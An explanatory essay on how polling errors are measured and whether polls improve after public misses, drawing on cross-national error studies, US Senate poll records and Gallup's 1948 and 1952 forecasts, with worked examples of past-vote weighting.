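# Do prediction methods improve after public failures? The polling record and its lessons for AI forecasting

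## How poll errors are measured and what would count as improvement

Pollsters ask a few hundred or a few thousand people how they will vote and use the answers to estimate how the whole electorate will vote. The election then shows how far off the estimate was, so polling has a public record of its errors going back decades, which most kinds of prediction lack. In the United States, polls understated support for Donald Trump in the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. In the midterm elections of November 2026, they understated support for the Democrats. In *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, Rothschild (2026) raised the possibility that corrections for the earlier errors had contributed to the new one.

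Pollsters change their methods after a miss. *Polling Accuracy*, a page from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, reports that after 1948 firms kept interviewing until the day before the election, and that after 2016 many more of them adjusted their samples for education. It is harder to establish whether such changes make the next polls better. People who forecast AI progress face the same problem when a system arrives years earlier or later than they expected.

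### The size and direction of a miss

Suppose the final poll has party A at 52% and party B at 48%, and the election ends 50–50. The absolute error on A's share is 2 points. The signed error also includes the direction, so it is 2 points too high for A. The error on the margin, the gap between the top two parties, is 4 points, because the poll had A ahead by 4 and the result was a tie. The error on the margin is always double the error on the share when there are only two parties, and often about double when there are more.

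Average absolute error and average signed error can differ across a set of polls. If half the polls in an election are 3 points too high for A and half are 3 points too low, the average absolute error is 3 and the average signed error is zero. If every poll is 3 points too high for A, both figures are 3, and averaging the polls does not reduce the error. The 2024 US polls were close to the second case. *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling*, AAPOR's own inquiry (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), reports an average absolute error of 3.3 points on the margin and an average signed error of 2.7 points towards the Democrats. For 2016 the figures were 5.2 and 3.1. Between the two elections, the average absolute error fell by more than a third, but the average signed error fell by only 0.4 points.

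Panagopoulos (2021) applied three academic measures to the 2020 polls. Two of them, M3 and M5, date from 1949. M3 is the average absolute error across the candidates' shares, and M5 is the absolute error on the margin. *A Review and Proposal for a New Measure of Poll Accuracy* (Martin, Traugott and Kennedy, 2005) proposed the third, A, to capture accuracy and bias together. A is the natural logarithm of the poll's ratio of the two parties' support divided by the same ratio in the result. A is zero for a perfect poll, and its sign shows which side the poll favoured. For the 52–48 poll above, A is about 0.08.

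The choice of measure matters most when a poll reports undecided voters. If a poll shows 47–43 with 10% undecided and the result is 52–48, M3 gives an error of 5 points, M5 gives zero, and A gives about 0.01.

Poll error figures that use different measures need converting before they can be compared. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 US state-level elections between 1998 and 2014 and found a typical error of 3.5 points. *So, how did the polls do in 2024?*, from forecaster Nate Silver's newsletter Silver Bulletin, reports an average error of 5.9 points since 1998. The first number is a root mean square error on one party's share (the square root of the average squared error), and the second is an average absolute error on the margin. Doubling 3.5 gives 7 points on the margin. If errors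 follow a bell curve, the average absolute error is about 0.8 times that, or 5.6, so the two figures describe nearly the same accuracy.

Even when the measure stays the same, a change in the mix of races can lower a year's average error. Silver Bulletin's average polling error for 2023–24 was 4.5 points, the lowest in its database, partly because there were few presidential primary polls, which have the largest errors.

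### Why naming the winner is a poor test

Polls in 2024 had the lowest average error of any year in Silver Bulletin's records, but they were also the least likely to show the eventual winner ahead, which is how many people judge polls. In 2024, 70% of polls had the winner ahead, compared with 78% over the whole period since 1998.

The closeness of the race explains the contradiction. Historically, the candidate ahead in a poll has won 56% of the time when the lead was under 3 points and 86% of the time when it was 6 to 10 points. If a poll's errors on the margin follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points, the poll will show candidate A ahead about 63% of the time in a race that A truly leads by 2 points, and about 95% of the time in a race that A leads by 10. A pollster who works only in tight races will therefore look worse than an equally accurate one who polls safe seats.

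A poll can also pass this test with a large error. Trump won Iowa by 13 points in 2024, and a poll showing him ahead by 1 would have passed. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that the polls got the direction of the election right but underestimated the Democrats' advantage. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) lists the Texas governor's race, where the polling average had the wrong candidate ahead, and the Georgia governor's race, where it had the right candidate ahead by far too little.

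Polling errors are more likely to become known as failures when the election is close. Gelman (2021) notes in *Failure and Success in Political Polling and Election Forecasting* that the 2016 polls gave Hillary Clinton 53% of the two-party vote, that she received 51%, and that she needed about 52% to win the presidency. The same 2-point error in a landslide would have drawn little comment, so the best-known failures are not simply the largest errors.

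### Where the errors come from

Sampling error is the chance error that comes from asking some people instead of everyone. For a simple random sample, pollsters express it as a 95% margin of error:

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the party's share and n is the number of respondents. With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the formula gives a margin of 3.1 points either way. With 400 respondents it gives 4.9 points, the figure in Penn State's *Ask an Expert* (2026). Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many respondents. The margin of error for one party's lead over another is about twice as large, so a 5-point lead in a poll of 1,000 is compatible with a tie.

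The formula assumes a probability sample, in which respondents are selected at random and everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. In a quota sample, the pollster sets targets, say 520 women and 480 men, and interviewers choose whom to interview to meet them. A poll can meet every target and still have too many supporters of A among its 520 women. The major US polls that used quotas in 1948 all predicted the wrong winner. Many cheap online polls today rely on opt-in samples of volunteers, and *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) reports that bogus respondents, some of them automated, are getting into these samples.

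Drawing names at random does not guarantee an accurate poll, because most of the people drawn never answer. Gelman puts typical response rates under 10%. Non-response biases the result when those who answer vote differently from those who do not, even if the difference is small. Suppose a pollster contacts 10,000 voters, split evenly between A and B, and 10% of A's supporters answer but only 9% of B's. The sample has 500 people for A and 450 for B, which puts A at 52.6%. Contacting 100,000 voters at the same response rates would still put A at 52.6%.

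Weighting is the usual remedy. Pollsters count some respondents more than others until the sample matches known facts about the population, such as its age or education. This works to the extent that people who answer resemble those in the same group who don't. Unequal weights also make the estimate noisier. For some leading polls, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues would raise the standard error by 30%, which would widen a margin of error of 3.1 points to about 4.

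Pollsters must also estimate who will vote. They do this with a likely-voter model, a rule that may draw on people's stated intentions or on whether they voted before. If adults divide evenly between candidates A and B, but 60% of A's supporters and 66% of B's turn out, B wins with 52.4%. A pollster who expects equal turnout will underestimate B's share by 2.4 points, even with a perfect sample. Asking people whether they will vote is unreliable because, as Dimock observes, they tend to report aspirations.

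Pollsters tend to reach and miss the same people, and they use similar rules for turnout, so most polls in an election share much of their error. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues averaged the polls in each race and found that the averages were much further from the results than random sampling allows. Simulated polls with twice the normal chance variation did not reproduce the gap either, so the polls in a given race had to share an error. This shared error was typically about 2 points on a party's share. Averaging does not reduce it, although ten polls of 1,000 people have a combined sampling margin of only about 1 point. The same study found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true result for only 73% of Senate polls and 88% of state-level presidential polls.

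Herding can hide the problem. For example, a pollster might find candidate A at 56% when every other poll has A at 51% or 52%, and either adjust the figure to 53% or not publish it. The individual poll may well become more accurate, but the polling average loses independent information. One sign of herding is that polls agree more closely than chance would normally allow. Separate random samples of 1,000 people should produce estimates of A's support with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points.

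Silver Bulletin credited herding with some of the low polling error in 2024, citing firms' reluctance to publish outliers. Pasek and colleagues tested for herding and found no evidence of it. They attribute the narrow spread of poll results to the wider use of political weighting, which pulls samples towards the same political balance. Their account is better supported because it rests on a test.

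### A worked example of past-vote weighting

Past-vote weighting adjusts the sample until respondents' reported vote at the last election matches the actual result. *Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that almost 70% of US national polls in 2024 weighted on party affiliation or past vote. Kennedy calls the practice controversial and the gain in accuracy modest.

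Suppose that A and B tied 50–50 at the last election. In a new poll, respondents recall having voted 55–45 for A. Of those who recall voting for A, 95% say they will again, and of those who recall voting for B, 10% now prefer A. Without weighting, A's share is 0.55 × 95% + 0.45 × 10% = 56.75%. To weight the poll to the last result, the pollster counts each past A voter as 0.91 of a person (50/55) and each past B voter as 1.11 (50/45). A's share becomes 0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 10% = 52.5%.

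Whether the weighted or unweighted figure is closer depends on who turns out. If past A voters and past B voters turn out equally, the electorate is 50–50 by past vote and the weighted figure is exact. If the electorate instead splits 53–47 for A by past vote, A's true share is 0.53 × 95% + 0.47 × 10% = 55.05%. The weighted poll is then 2.55 points too low for A, while the unweighted poll is only 1.7 points too high.

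| Past vote of those who turn out (A–B) | True share for A | Error of the unweighted poll | Error of the weighted poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 52.5% | +4.25 | 0 |
| 52.5–47.5 | 54.6% | +2.1 | −2.1 |
| 53–47 | 55.05% | +1.7 | −2.55 |
| 55–45 | 56.75% | 0 | −4.25 |

Weighting neither helps nor hurts if the electorate split 52.5–47.5, halfway between the sample and the last result. It helps if the sample's surplus of A voters comes mostly from B voters not answering the poll, and hurts if it comes mostly from B voters planning to stay at home. The two cases can look identical in a single poll.

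Something close to the harmful case occurred in 2026. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, describes a poll that weighted its sample of all adults to match Trump's narrow 2024 win. Respondents who said they would definitely vote had backed Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent, by 5.2 points in 2024, and the people who actually voted in 2026 had backed her by about 5. Morris blames most of the 2026 miss on likely-voter models that relied on past turnout.

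Weighting by recalled vote can also introduce error when people misreport how they voted. Suppose a perfect sample of 1,000 contains 500 past voters for each party. Since the last election, 25 A voters have switched to B and 50 B voters have switched to A, and those 50 now say they voted for A last time. The unweighted share for A is 525 out of 1,000, which is correct. But recalled vote is 55–45, so weighting it to the true 50–50 counts the loyal B voters up and everyone else down, and A falls to 47.7%. Not all real switchers misreport their past vote, but Nuttycombe and Foley's *Total Recall Bias* found that a disproportionate number of 2024 Trump voters no longer said they had supported him, and estimated that this led standard polls of the 2026 House vote to understate the Democrats by 1 to 2 points.

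Good records reduce that risk. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* explains that, right after an election, the Center asks members of its standing panel how they voted and checks official files to see whether they voted. The Center adds that weighting generally works better when the pattern of non-response repeats than when it varies between elections.

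### Smaller errors, no change, or reversal

Measuring whether polls improved after a miss requires recording both the size and the direction of the error. Suppose polls overstated party A's margin by 4 points, and pollsters then changed their methods. If the next election's polls overstate A's margin by 1 point, the error has shrunk. If they overstate it by 4 points again, the error is unchanged. If they understate it by 4 points, the error has reversed direction, but absolute error alone would show no change. US Senate polls reversed in this way in 2022. According to *Are the polls overestimating Democrats again?* (Morris, 2026), they had overstated Democrats by about 3 points on average over the four previous election cycles, and then understated them by about 3 points.

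Chance alone can produce all of these outcomes. Suppose pollsters never changed anything and the shared error in each election were a fresh draw from the same distribution, centred on zero. After a miss larger than 90% of all misses, the next would be smaller nine times in ten, and half of all misses would be followed by an error in the opposite direction. Pollsters who investigate only after their worst years would therefore usually see an improvement, even if they changed nothing. The assumption is plausible for the United States, where Pasek and colleagues report that polls have understated each party about equally often since the 1930s.

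One election after a reform is thus weak evidence of whether the reform worked or went too far. A better approach is to calculate estimates from the same interviews with and without the new method, as the worked example does, and compare both with the election result.

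## The long-run record: polls in 45 countries since 1942

Data from several hundred elections might show whether polling improves over time, even though one election cannot settle whether a correction worked. In *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, Jennings and Wlezien (2018) collected 30,916 national polls from 351 general elections in 45 countries between 1942 and 2017. They found that polls since 2000 had been about as accurate as polls in the 1940s, although many commentators argued after the British election of 2015 and the US election of 2016 that polling was in crisis.

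### From raw polls to a trend

The collection covers presidential elections in 23 countries and legislative elections in 31. It leaves out referendums and polls of single states or regions. Thirteen countries have ten or more elections each and account for three quarters of the total, including 55 elections in the United States. The other countries average fewer than three, which makes it hard to track what happened after a miss.

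Jennings and Wlezien dated each poll by the middle day of its interviews and averaged all the polls that fell on the same day. They calculated the absolute error on each party's share. In the last week of the 2015 British campaign, for example, the polls had the Conservatives at 33.2% and the party won 37.8%, an error of 4.6 points.

The average error shrank as election day approached, from close to 4 points in polls taken 150 to 200 days ahead to about 3 points at 50 days and under 2 on the eve of the vote. Some of the early error comes from voters changing their minds, so Jennings and Wlezien used only final-week polls to compare periods. That left 1,339 polls from 220 elections in 32 countries, or about six per election. From these they calculated 763 errors, one for each party or candidate in each election.

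A simple average by decade could still mislead, because the mix of elections changed as more countries began polling. Jennings and Wlezien therefore fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature of an election while holding the others fixed:

absolute error = a + b₁(presidential) + b₂(proportional representation) + b₃(candidate-centred system) + b₄(more than three effective parties) + b₅(governing party) + b₆(party above 20%) + b₇(year)

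Each feature in brackets, except the year, is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The number of effective parties is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares, so a 50–50 split counts as 2 parties and a 50–25–25 split as 2.7. The coefficient b₇ is the yearly change in the error, in points, with the other features held fixed.

### No trend overall, a small decline in eleven countries

The average error was 2.1 points in the 1940s and 1950s, 2.1 in the 1960s and 1970s, and 2.0 since 2000. With the controls, the estimated change was −0.001 points a year, or less than 0.1 points over 75 years. Chance alone would produce a trend at least that large 85% of the time.

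Eleven countries had regular polls from 1977 onwards: Australia, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. In these countries the error fell by about 0.02 points a year. Jennings and Wlezien estimate the total decline at roughly 0.8 points over 40 years, compared with an average error of 2.0 points. With the controls, the decline was about 0.01 points a year, which was still statistically significant. The year alone explains only 2% of the variation in these countries' errors, so an election's date is a poor guide to how accurate its polls were.

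The decline also depends on the measure. It appears in the error in a party's share, but Jennings and Wlezien found no significant trend in the error in the margin, either in the eleven countries or in the full set.

Part of the decline may be due to a larger number of polls. Jennings and Wlezien averaged all the final-week polls in each election, and averaging reduces sampling error. Suppose the polls share an error with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each poll interviews 1,000 people about a party with 40% support. An average of two such polls would typically miss by about 1.8 points, and an average of ten by about 1.6. Going from two polls to ten would cut the error by nearly 0.2 points even if polling methods did not improve.

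Polling errors were also close to the long-run average in the elections that prompted the talk of crisis. The average error for parties with over 20% of the vote was 2.3 points from 1942 to 2014. It was 2.6 points for the leading parties in the 2015 to 2017 elections that Jennings and Wlezien examined, which included the British and American surprises.

### Which elections have larger errors

The table gives the average error for each kind of election or party, and the difference that remains after controls. Standard errors are in brackets. The averages for voting systems, number of parties, party size and governing parties cover legislative elections only.

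| Comparison | Average errors (points) | Difference with controls, all countries | Difference with controls, 11 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential v. legislative | 2.7 v. 1.8 | +0.53 (0.18) | −0.26 (0.22) |
| Proportional v. single-member districts | 1.6 v. 2.3 | −0.83 (0.33) | −0.77 (0.32) |
| Party above 20% v. smaller party | 2.3 v. 1.3 | +0.90 (0.13) | +0.92 (0.17) |
| Governing v. opposition party | 2.1 v. 1.7 | +0.02 (0.14) | +0.07 (0.17) |
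| More than three effective parties v. fewer | 1.7 v. 2.2 | +0.17 (0.16) | +0.12 (0.21) |

Party size has the clearest effect on polling errors, which are larger for larger parties, as sampling theory predicts. In a random sample of 1,000, the standard error is about 1.5 points for a party at 40% and 0.9 for a party at 10%. The largest errors therefore tend to fall on the parties competing for power. Errors are about 0.8 points smaller under proportional representation, which allots seats roughly in line with votes, than in single-member districts, where each seat goes to the local winner. Jennings and Wlezien suggest that voters in proportional systems follow party loyalties, which are steadier than opinions of individual candidates.

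Their tables do not support the statement in their closing discussion that errors are lower in presidential elections, at least in the United States and France. Across all countries, presidential errors were about half a point larger after the controls. In the eleven-country group, where only the United States and France contribute presidential elections, presidential errors were an estimated 0.26 points smaller, but the standard error is nearly as large, so there is no clear difference.

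### Real error and stated error

For 16 countries, Jennings and Wlezien used the polls' sample sizes to calculate that chance alone should produce an average error of 0.7 points. The actual average was 1.8 points. If sampling error and the other errors are independent, their squares add, so sampling accounts for only about 15% of the total squared error. Even infinitely large samples would have reduced the average error only to about 1.7 points.

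In the US state polls that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues studied, the typical error was about twice what most stated margins imply. Simple random samples of the same sizes would have missed by about 2 points for every office. The actual errors were 3.9 points for governors' races, 3.7 for the Senate and 2.5 for the presidency. The shared error averaged 2.3 points for governors, 2.1 for the Senate and 1.2 for the presidency. Presidential polls may have been more accurate because turnout is easier to predict in those years. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues also suggest that pollsters may spend more on their most visible polls.

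Polls in the same state tended to miss in the same direction across offices. The correlation of shared errors was 0.50 between Senate and presidential races and 0.45 between Senate and governors' races. Unexpectedly high turnout among one party's supporters would have this effect because it changes the result of every race on the ballot.

Some apparent polling error may come from voters changing their minds late. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues allowed opinion to move only in a straight line over the last three weeks. Tierney and Volfovsky's *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) let it drift from day to day and fixed its final value at the election result. The paper concluded that earlier estimates of the polls' directional error were too extreme by 10% in presidential races and 25% in Senate races. Late shifts therefore explain part of the gap between real and stated error, but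 most of the shared error remains.

### What a flat average can hide

Jennings and Wlezien end by suggesting that misses can lead to "methodological reflection and innovation, and in turn improvements in polling". Their regression does not test this. It includes the year of each election but nothing about the previous election, so it does not distinguish elections held straight after a miss from others.

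Polls could improve after misses without producing a long-run trend. Suppose a country's polls have errors of 4, 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5 points in five successive elections, and then the cycle repeats. The error drops right after each miss, but the average is 1.9 points in every cycle, so the regression shows no trend. The eleven-country decline is also ambiguous, because errors could fall steadily as polls became more numerous, even if pollsters learned nothing from their failures.

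The study also doesn't show when polling errors reversed direction, because it counts only absolute errors. Jennings and Wlezien left direction out because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel when pooled. When the shares in a poll and in the result both add up to 100%, overstating one party means understating others by the same total. The 45 party systems also have no common left or right side.

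The direction of polling errors is easier to follow within one country. In the United States, polls overstated Democratic margins by about 3 points in both 2016 and 2024. Between those years, according to AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025), they overstated the Democratic margin by 0.1 points in 2018 and 4.6 in 2020, and the Republican margin by 0.6 in 2022. Since the 1930s, polls have rarely erred in the same direction for more than a couple of presidential elections in a row. That pattern could come from pollsters correcting their mistakes or from chance.

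The flat trend in polling error has at least two possible explanations. The fixes may have done nothing, or they may have worked only well enough to offset new difficulties, above all the collapse in response rates. Jennings and Wlezien favour the second. They note that the share of people who answered telephone surveys fell from more than a third to about 9% in the twenty years before their study, and they infer that pollsters adapted, mainly by weighting. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues also found no consistent trend in shared error, in a period when response rates fell just as sharply. They suggest that demographic adjustments corrected much of the error from non-response but did little to reduce error from uncertain turnout.

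The second reading assumes that falling response rates would have made polls worse, which is not necessarily true. In the earlier example, response rates of 10% and 9% put A at 52.6% in a tied race, and rates of 36% and 32.4% would have done the same. The bias depends on the ratio between the two groups' response rates, so an overall decline increases the bias only if one group's rate falls proportionally faster than the other's. To show that weighting offset a growing problem, researchers would need to recompute old and new polls with and without it. Jennings and Wlezien had too little information on pollsters' past practices to do so.

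### More countries, and a closer look at Britain

In *Towards a New Ontology of Polling Inaccuracy*, a doctoral thesis at Swansea University, Tudor (2023) extended the record to 11,832 campaign polls from 497 elections in 83 countries between 1936 and 2020, and again found no notable improvement since 1945. Tudor calls this a Red Queen problem, after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place. Tudor argues that pollsters improved their methods while their task became harder, because voters in established democracies became less loyal to parties and polling spread to new democracies where people had once risked punishment for stating political views.

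Tudor considers five explanations for the flat line:

1. Pollsters ignored the inquiries into their failures.
2. Each election brought a different fault, so the previous repair was of little use.
3. Some faults could not be fixed, or came back in a new form.
4. Polling spread to countries where it is harder.
5. Elections within the same country vary in how hard they are to poll.

Tudor rejects the first, partly because firms lose their reputations after a miss and have visibly changed their methods. Tudor also argues that errors should have fallen anyway as polls multiplied, because random errors cancel out. That argument fails for Tudor's measure, which averages the absolute errors of individual polls. If every poll misses by 2 points, the average error is 2 points whether there are ten polls or a hundred.

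Jennings and Wlezien provide some support for the fourth explanation, since they found a decline once they held the set of countries fixed. The second explanation matters most for anyone hoping to learn from a miss. Tudor reviewed past inquiries and found that each one blamed a different combination of faults. If the faults do differ each time, a pollster can fix the last one and still miss by as much at the next election.

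*A Moving Target?* (Tudor and Wall, 2021) uses 794 campaign polls to give the average polling error in each of Britain's 21 general elections from 1945 to 2019. These figures allow a rough test of whether polls improve after public failures. Tudor and Wall converted each poll into parliamentary seats and checked whether it correctly indicated which party would be largest and whether any party would win a majority. Most polls failed this check in 1964, 1970, 1992, 2015 and 2017. The average error was larger at the next election in four of these five cases. Across all five, it averaged 2.7 points at the failed election and 2.8 at the next.

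A different test gives a less clear answer. It groups elections by whether their polling errors were above average, rather than by whether polls pointed to the wrong outcome, and then examines the election that followed each one.

| Period | Next error after an above-average error | Next error after a below-average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–2019 | 2.7 points (11 cases) | 2.2 points (9 cases) |
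| 1970–2019 | 2.7 points (8 cases) | 3.2 points (5 cases) |

Over the whole period, large errors tended to follow large errors. From 1970 onwards, they more often followed small ones, as they would if polls improved after a miss. The difference comes from the elections of 1950 to 1966, whose errors were all low, averaging 1.6 points against 2.9 since 1970. Polling may have been easier then, but smaller parties also won few votes in most of those elections, and polling errors for small parties are small, which lowers the average. Neither row has enough elections to distinguish learning from chance. The figures also cover the whole campaign, so some of the measured error reflects real changes of opinion.

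The two tests differ because in Britain, as in the United States, the best-known polling failures often don't have the largest errors. The 2015 polls had a below-average error of 2.3 points, but all of them pointed to the wrong outcome. The largest error, 3.7 points, came in 1983, when every poll pointed to the right outcome.

Tudor and Wall also measured how much of the variation in error lies between elections rather than between polls in the same election. They used the intra-class correlation, which is the variance between elections divided by the total variance. It ranges from zero, when errors in the same election are no more alike than errors in different elections, to one, when all polls in an election have the same error. For Britain it was 29% to 33%, depending on the error measure. For an updated version of the Jennings and Wlezien data, with 400 elections in 50 countries, it was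 50% to 68%.

Tudor and Wall conclude that some elections are harder to poll than others, especially when voters' reasons for choosing a party have changed since the last one. Pollsters may then be "fighting the last war", using methods suited to the previous election. The figures are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that most firms in a country share the same flawed method. Either explanation would lead polls of the same election to have similar errors, so the intra-class correlation cannot distinguish between them.

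### Smaller but more uniform errors in US Senate polls

Senate elections include many races on the same day between the same two parties, so the direction of a polling error has a consistent meaning, which it lacks in the cross-national data. *Electoral predictors of polling errors* (Chen, Körtner and colleagues, 2023) analyses 9,298 polls from 367 Senate elections between 1990 and 2022. It extends the model of Shirani-Mehr and colleagues, which separates the error shared by a race's polls from the extra variation between them. It also allows for shifts in opinion during the campaign and estimates the shared error as of election day. The replication data that Chen (2025) deposited for a later version cover 6,375 polls and 318 elections, with the same main finding.

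In the 1990s the shared errors were large in many states and went in both directions. They then became smaller and more similar across states, and the polls within each race agreed more closely. Between 2014 and 2020 most errors were moderate and understated support for the Republican candidates, but that pattern disappeared in 2022.

A forecast of the whole Senate can get worse even as the polls in each race get more accurate. Suppose polls in ten races each miss by 3 points, in random directions. Most of the errors cancel, so the average lean toward one party will typically be about 1 point. If all ten polls instead miss by 2 points in the same direction, the average absolute error is a third smaller, but the average lean is 2 points, about twice as large.

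Chen and colleagues list several possible causes of the trend: better and more standardised methods, herding, or voters and pollsters behaving more alike from state to state. Each would make errors smaller or more uniform, so the trend alone cannot show which was responsible. For 2022, they suggest that new Republican-leaning pollsters may have offset the earlier lean towards Democrats. If so, the lean could have shrunk even if established firms had corrected nothing. They also point out that pollsters keep changing their methods in response to failures, so the errors researchers are trying to explain keep changing too.

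### The record since 2017

Later US figures fit the flat long-run average. Prospect's *US election 2024* (2024) put the error in the national polls at 1.5 points per candidate. The error had been larger in eight earlier presidential elections since the mid-1950s, smaller in four and about the same in five. The size of the 2024 error was therefore ordinary, even though the polls understated Trump's support for the third election in a row.

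Researchers at the University of Konstanz are building a larger collection. The German research funder DFG's page for the project, *Political Predictors of Polling Errors*, describes more than 74,000 polls from over 2,400 elections in 60 countries, from 1979 to the present. *Bias and Variance in Multiparty Election Polls* (Selb, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adapts the shared-error model to elections with more than two parties and applies it to 5,240 German polls. With such a model and enough consecutive elections, researchers could track each party's signed error from one election to the next and count how often a miss shrinks, persists or reverses.

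## The United States after 1948: replacing quota samples

George Gallup's firm published a final estimate for every US presidential election from 1936 to 2012, so its signed errors can be compared before and after the polling failure of 1948. That year, all three leading national pollsters wrongly predicted that the Republican Thomas Dewey would beat the Democratic president, Harry Truman. Over the following years, pollsters changed how they drew their samples and continued interviewing until closer to election day. In 1952 they also allowed for a late swing to the Democrats like the one they had missed in 1948, but no such swing occurred.

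### The Literary Digest and Gallup in 1936

Gallup made his name when a much larger poll failed. The Literary Digest, a weekly magazine, mailed about 10 million ballots before the 1936 election and got nearly 2.4 million back. The returned ballots favored the Republican Alf Landon over President Franklin Roosevelt, 54% to 41%, but Roosevelt won with 61% of the vote. Gallup used a quota sample of about 50,000 and had Roosevelt ahead. *Sample Surveys*, a textbook chapter from the Online Consortium of Oklahoma, says he also predicted the Digest's figures to within about 1 point.

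Gallup blamed the Digest's mailing list, drawn largely from telephone directories and car registrations, which favoured the well-off. Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, tested that explanation with a Gallup survey from May 1937, which asked people whether they had received a Digest ballot and returned it. Roosevelt won 62.5% of the two-party vote in the election, but had 56.6% among everyone on the list and 42.9% among those who replied. The list therefore caused 5.9 points of the error and non-response caused 13.7. The survey is imperfect because far more people said they had returned a ballot than had done so, and Lusinchi had to reweight the answers.

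Gallup's explanation suited his own method. If the Digest's only fault was polling too many rich people, then a sample with the right number of poor people would be sound, whoever the interviewers picked within each group. Gallup's own 1936 estimate was 12.9 points off on the margin, a larger error than the one that embarrassed him in 1948. But he had predicted the right winner, and Lusinchi (2018) notes that his estimate passed for "astounding accuracy".

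### The 1948 miss

Gallup's final figures in 1948 were 49.5% for Dewey and 44.5% for Truman. Random Services' *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls* reports that Archibald Crossley had Dewey ahead 50–45 and Elmo Roper had him ahead 53–38, and that all three pollsters used quotas. Truman won 49.5% to 45.1%. Gallup and Crossley therefore missed the margin by 9.4 points, and Roper missed it by more than 19.

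Roper, Gallup and Crossley all stopped polling before the 1948 campaign ended. Roper announced in early September that he would release no more results because Dewey was so far ahead, according to Nieman Lab's *Don't trust the polls?* (2024). Gallup's final estimate came from interviews in mid-October, as The Christian Science Monitor's *The Gallup scorecard* shows, and Crossley also finished that month. Crossley later explained that the pollsters had learned to poll in the Roosevelt years, when few voters changed their minds late in a campaign.

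### What the inquiry could establish

Within days of the election, the Social Science Research Council appointed a committee of investigators, which produced *The Pre-Election Polls of 1948*, by the statistician Frederick Mosteller and colleagues, in five weeks. Martin and colleagues note that the pollsters cooperated fully, and that the committee considered its work preliminary and hoped for more thorough studies. Investigators and pollsters discussed late decisions, undecided voters, quota interviewing and turnout as possible causes of the polling failure.

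Samuel Stouffer, a Harvard sociologist on the committee, said that about one voter in seven had decided in the last two weeks and that three quarters of them chose Truman (Lukas 1952, *Stouffer Says Odds Even on Adlai*). If the other six in seven split exactly as Gallup's October sample did, Truman's share would be 6/7 × 44.5% + 1/7 × 75% = 48.9%, and Dewey's would be 46.0%. Late decisions would then explain about 8 points of Gallup's 9.4-point error on the margin. That estimate is probably too high, because some late deciders must already have named a candidate in October.

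The Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan, a leading user of probability samples, had evidence against the quotas from its own small survey, which found the race tied, with 20% undecided. Angus Campbell of the Center told the 1949 conference of the American Association for Public Opinion Research that there was little doubt that the pollsters' samples contained errors. The conference record, *Proceedings of the American Association for Public Opinion Research* (1949), also summarises a paper by J. Stevens Stock and Joseph Hochstim on how much results depend on the interviewer. They compared the answers that different interviewers collected in the same areas and measured how much more the answers varied than expected by chance. The extra variation was often several times the sampling variance, and it tended to be smaller when interviewers had less freedom to choose respondents.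 The method cannot detect a bias that all interviewers share, such as avoiding the poorest streets.

The pollsters disagreed about how much turnout had mattered. Roper studied election returns from seven large cities and 112 industrial counties and concluded that more low-income voters and fewer high-income voters had turned out. In Boston's poorest wards the Republican share fell from 32.2% in 1944 to 17.5% in 1948. "What we really failed to find out last November was who would vote," he told the conference. Crossley thought that nonvoters might have divided between the parties in nearly the same ratio as voters, in which case turnout would have made little difference. Ward returns do not show whether the same people changed sides or different people voted, so they cannot settle the question.

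Frederick Stephan, another committee member, told the same meeting that the inquiry had found sources of error in every phase of polling but could not determine how much each had contributed. He warned against letting the public think that the weaknesses had been corrected. Lusinchi argues that the report was restrained on sampling because social scientists were trying to win a place in the planned National Science Foundation, and a public fight over quotas would have damaged their case.

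The pollsters promised changes anyway. Crossley said he would poll until the last possible minute, study turnout and make no flat prediction, even on election eve. Gallup was designing a national probability sample and had studied when 31,000 people were at home so that interviewers would need fewer return visits. Roper said he might not publish a forecast at all.

### The undecided voters of 1952

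In 1952, the Republican Dwight Eisenhower ran against the Democrat Adlai Stevenson. Stouffer said on election day that the pollsters had greatly improved their sampling, were reaching further into the poorest groups, and were interviewing in the evening to catch working men at home. Gallup and Roper had also polled up to the last minute. Gallup's final poll had Eisenhower at 47% and Stevenson at 40%, with 13% undecided.

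The result depended on the 13% who were undecided, and the pollsters took 1948 as their guide. In September, Time reported Gallup's reminder that most undecided voters had gone Democratic in 1948. Time also reported that during the campaign Gallup published sectional polls that allocated the undecided 3 to 1 to the Democrats, the ratio by which, according to Stouffer, they had gone to Truman. *Real Clear Politics Average Accuracy Record*, from the American Presidency Project, lists Gallup's final estimate as 51–49 for Eisenhower, which gives Stevenson about 9 of the 13 points. Eisenhower won by 55.1% to 44.4%.

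Gallup's published figures allow a comparison of the same interviews with and without the correction:

| Treatment of the 13% undecided | Eisenhower–Stevenson | Error on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Split like the decided voters | 54.0–46.0 | 2.7 points too low for Eisenhower |
| Split evenly | 53.5–46.5 | 3.7 too low |
| Gallup's final estimate | 51–49 | 8.7 too low |
| Split 3 to 1 for Stevenson | 50.25–49.75 | 10.2 too low |

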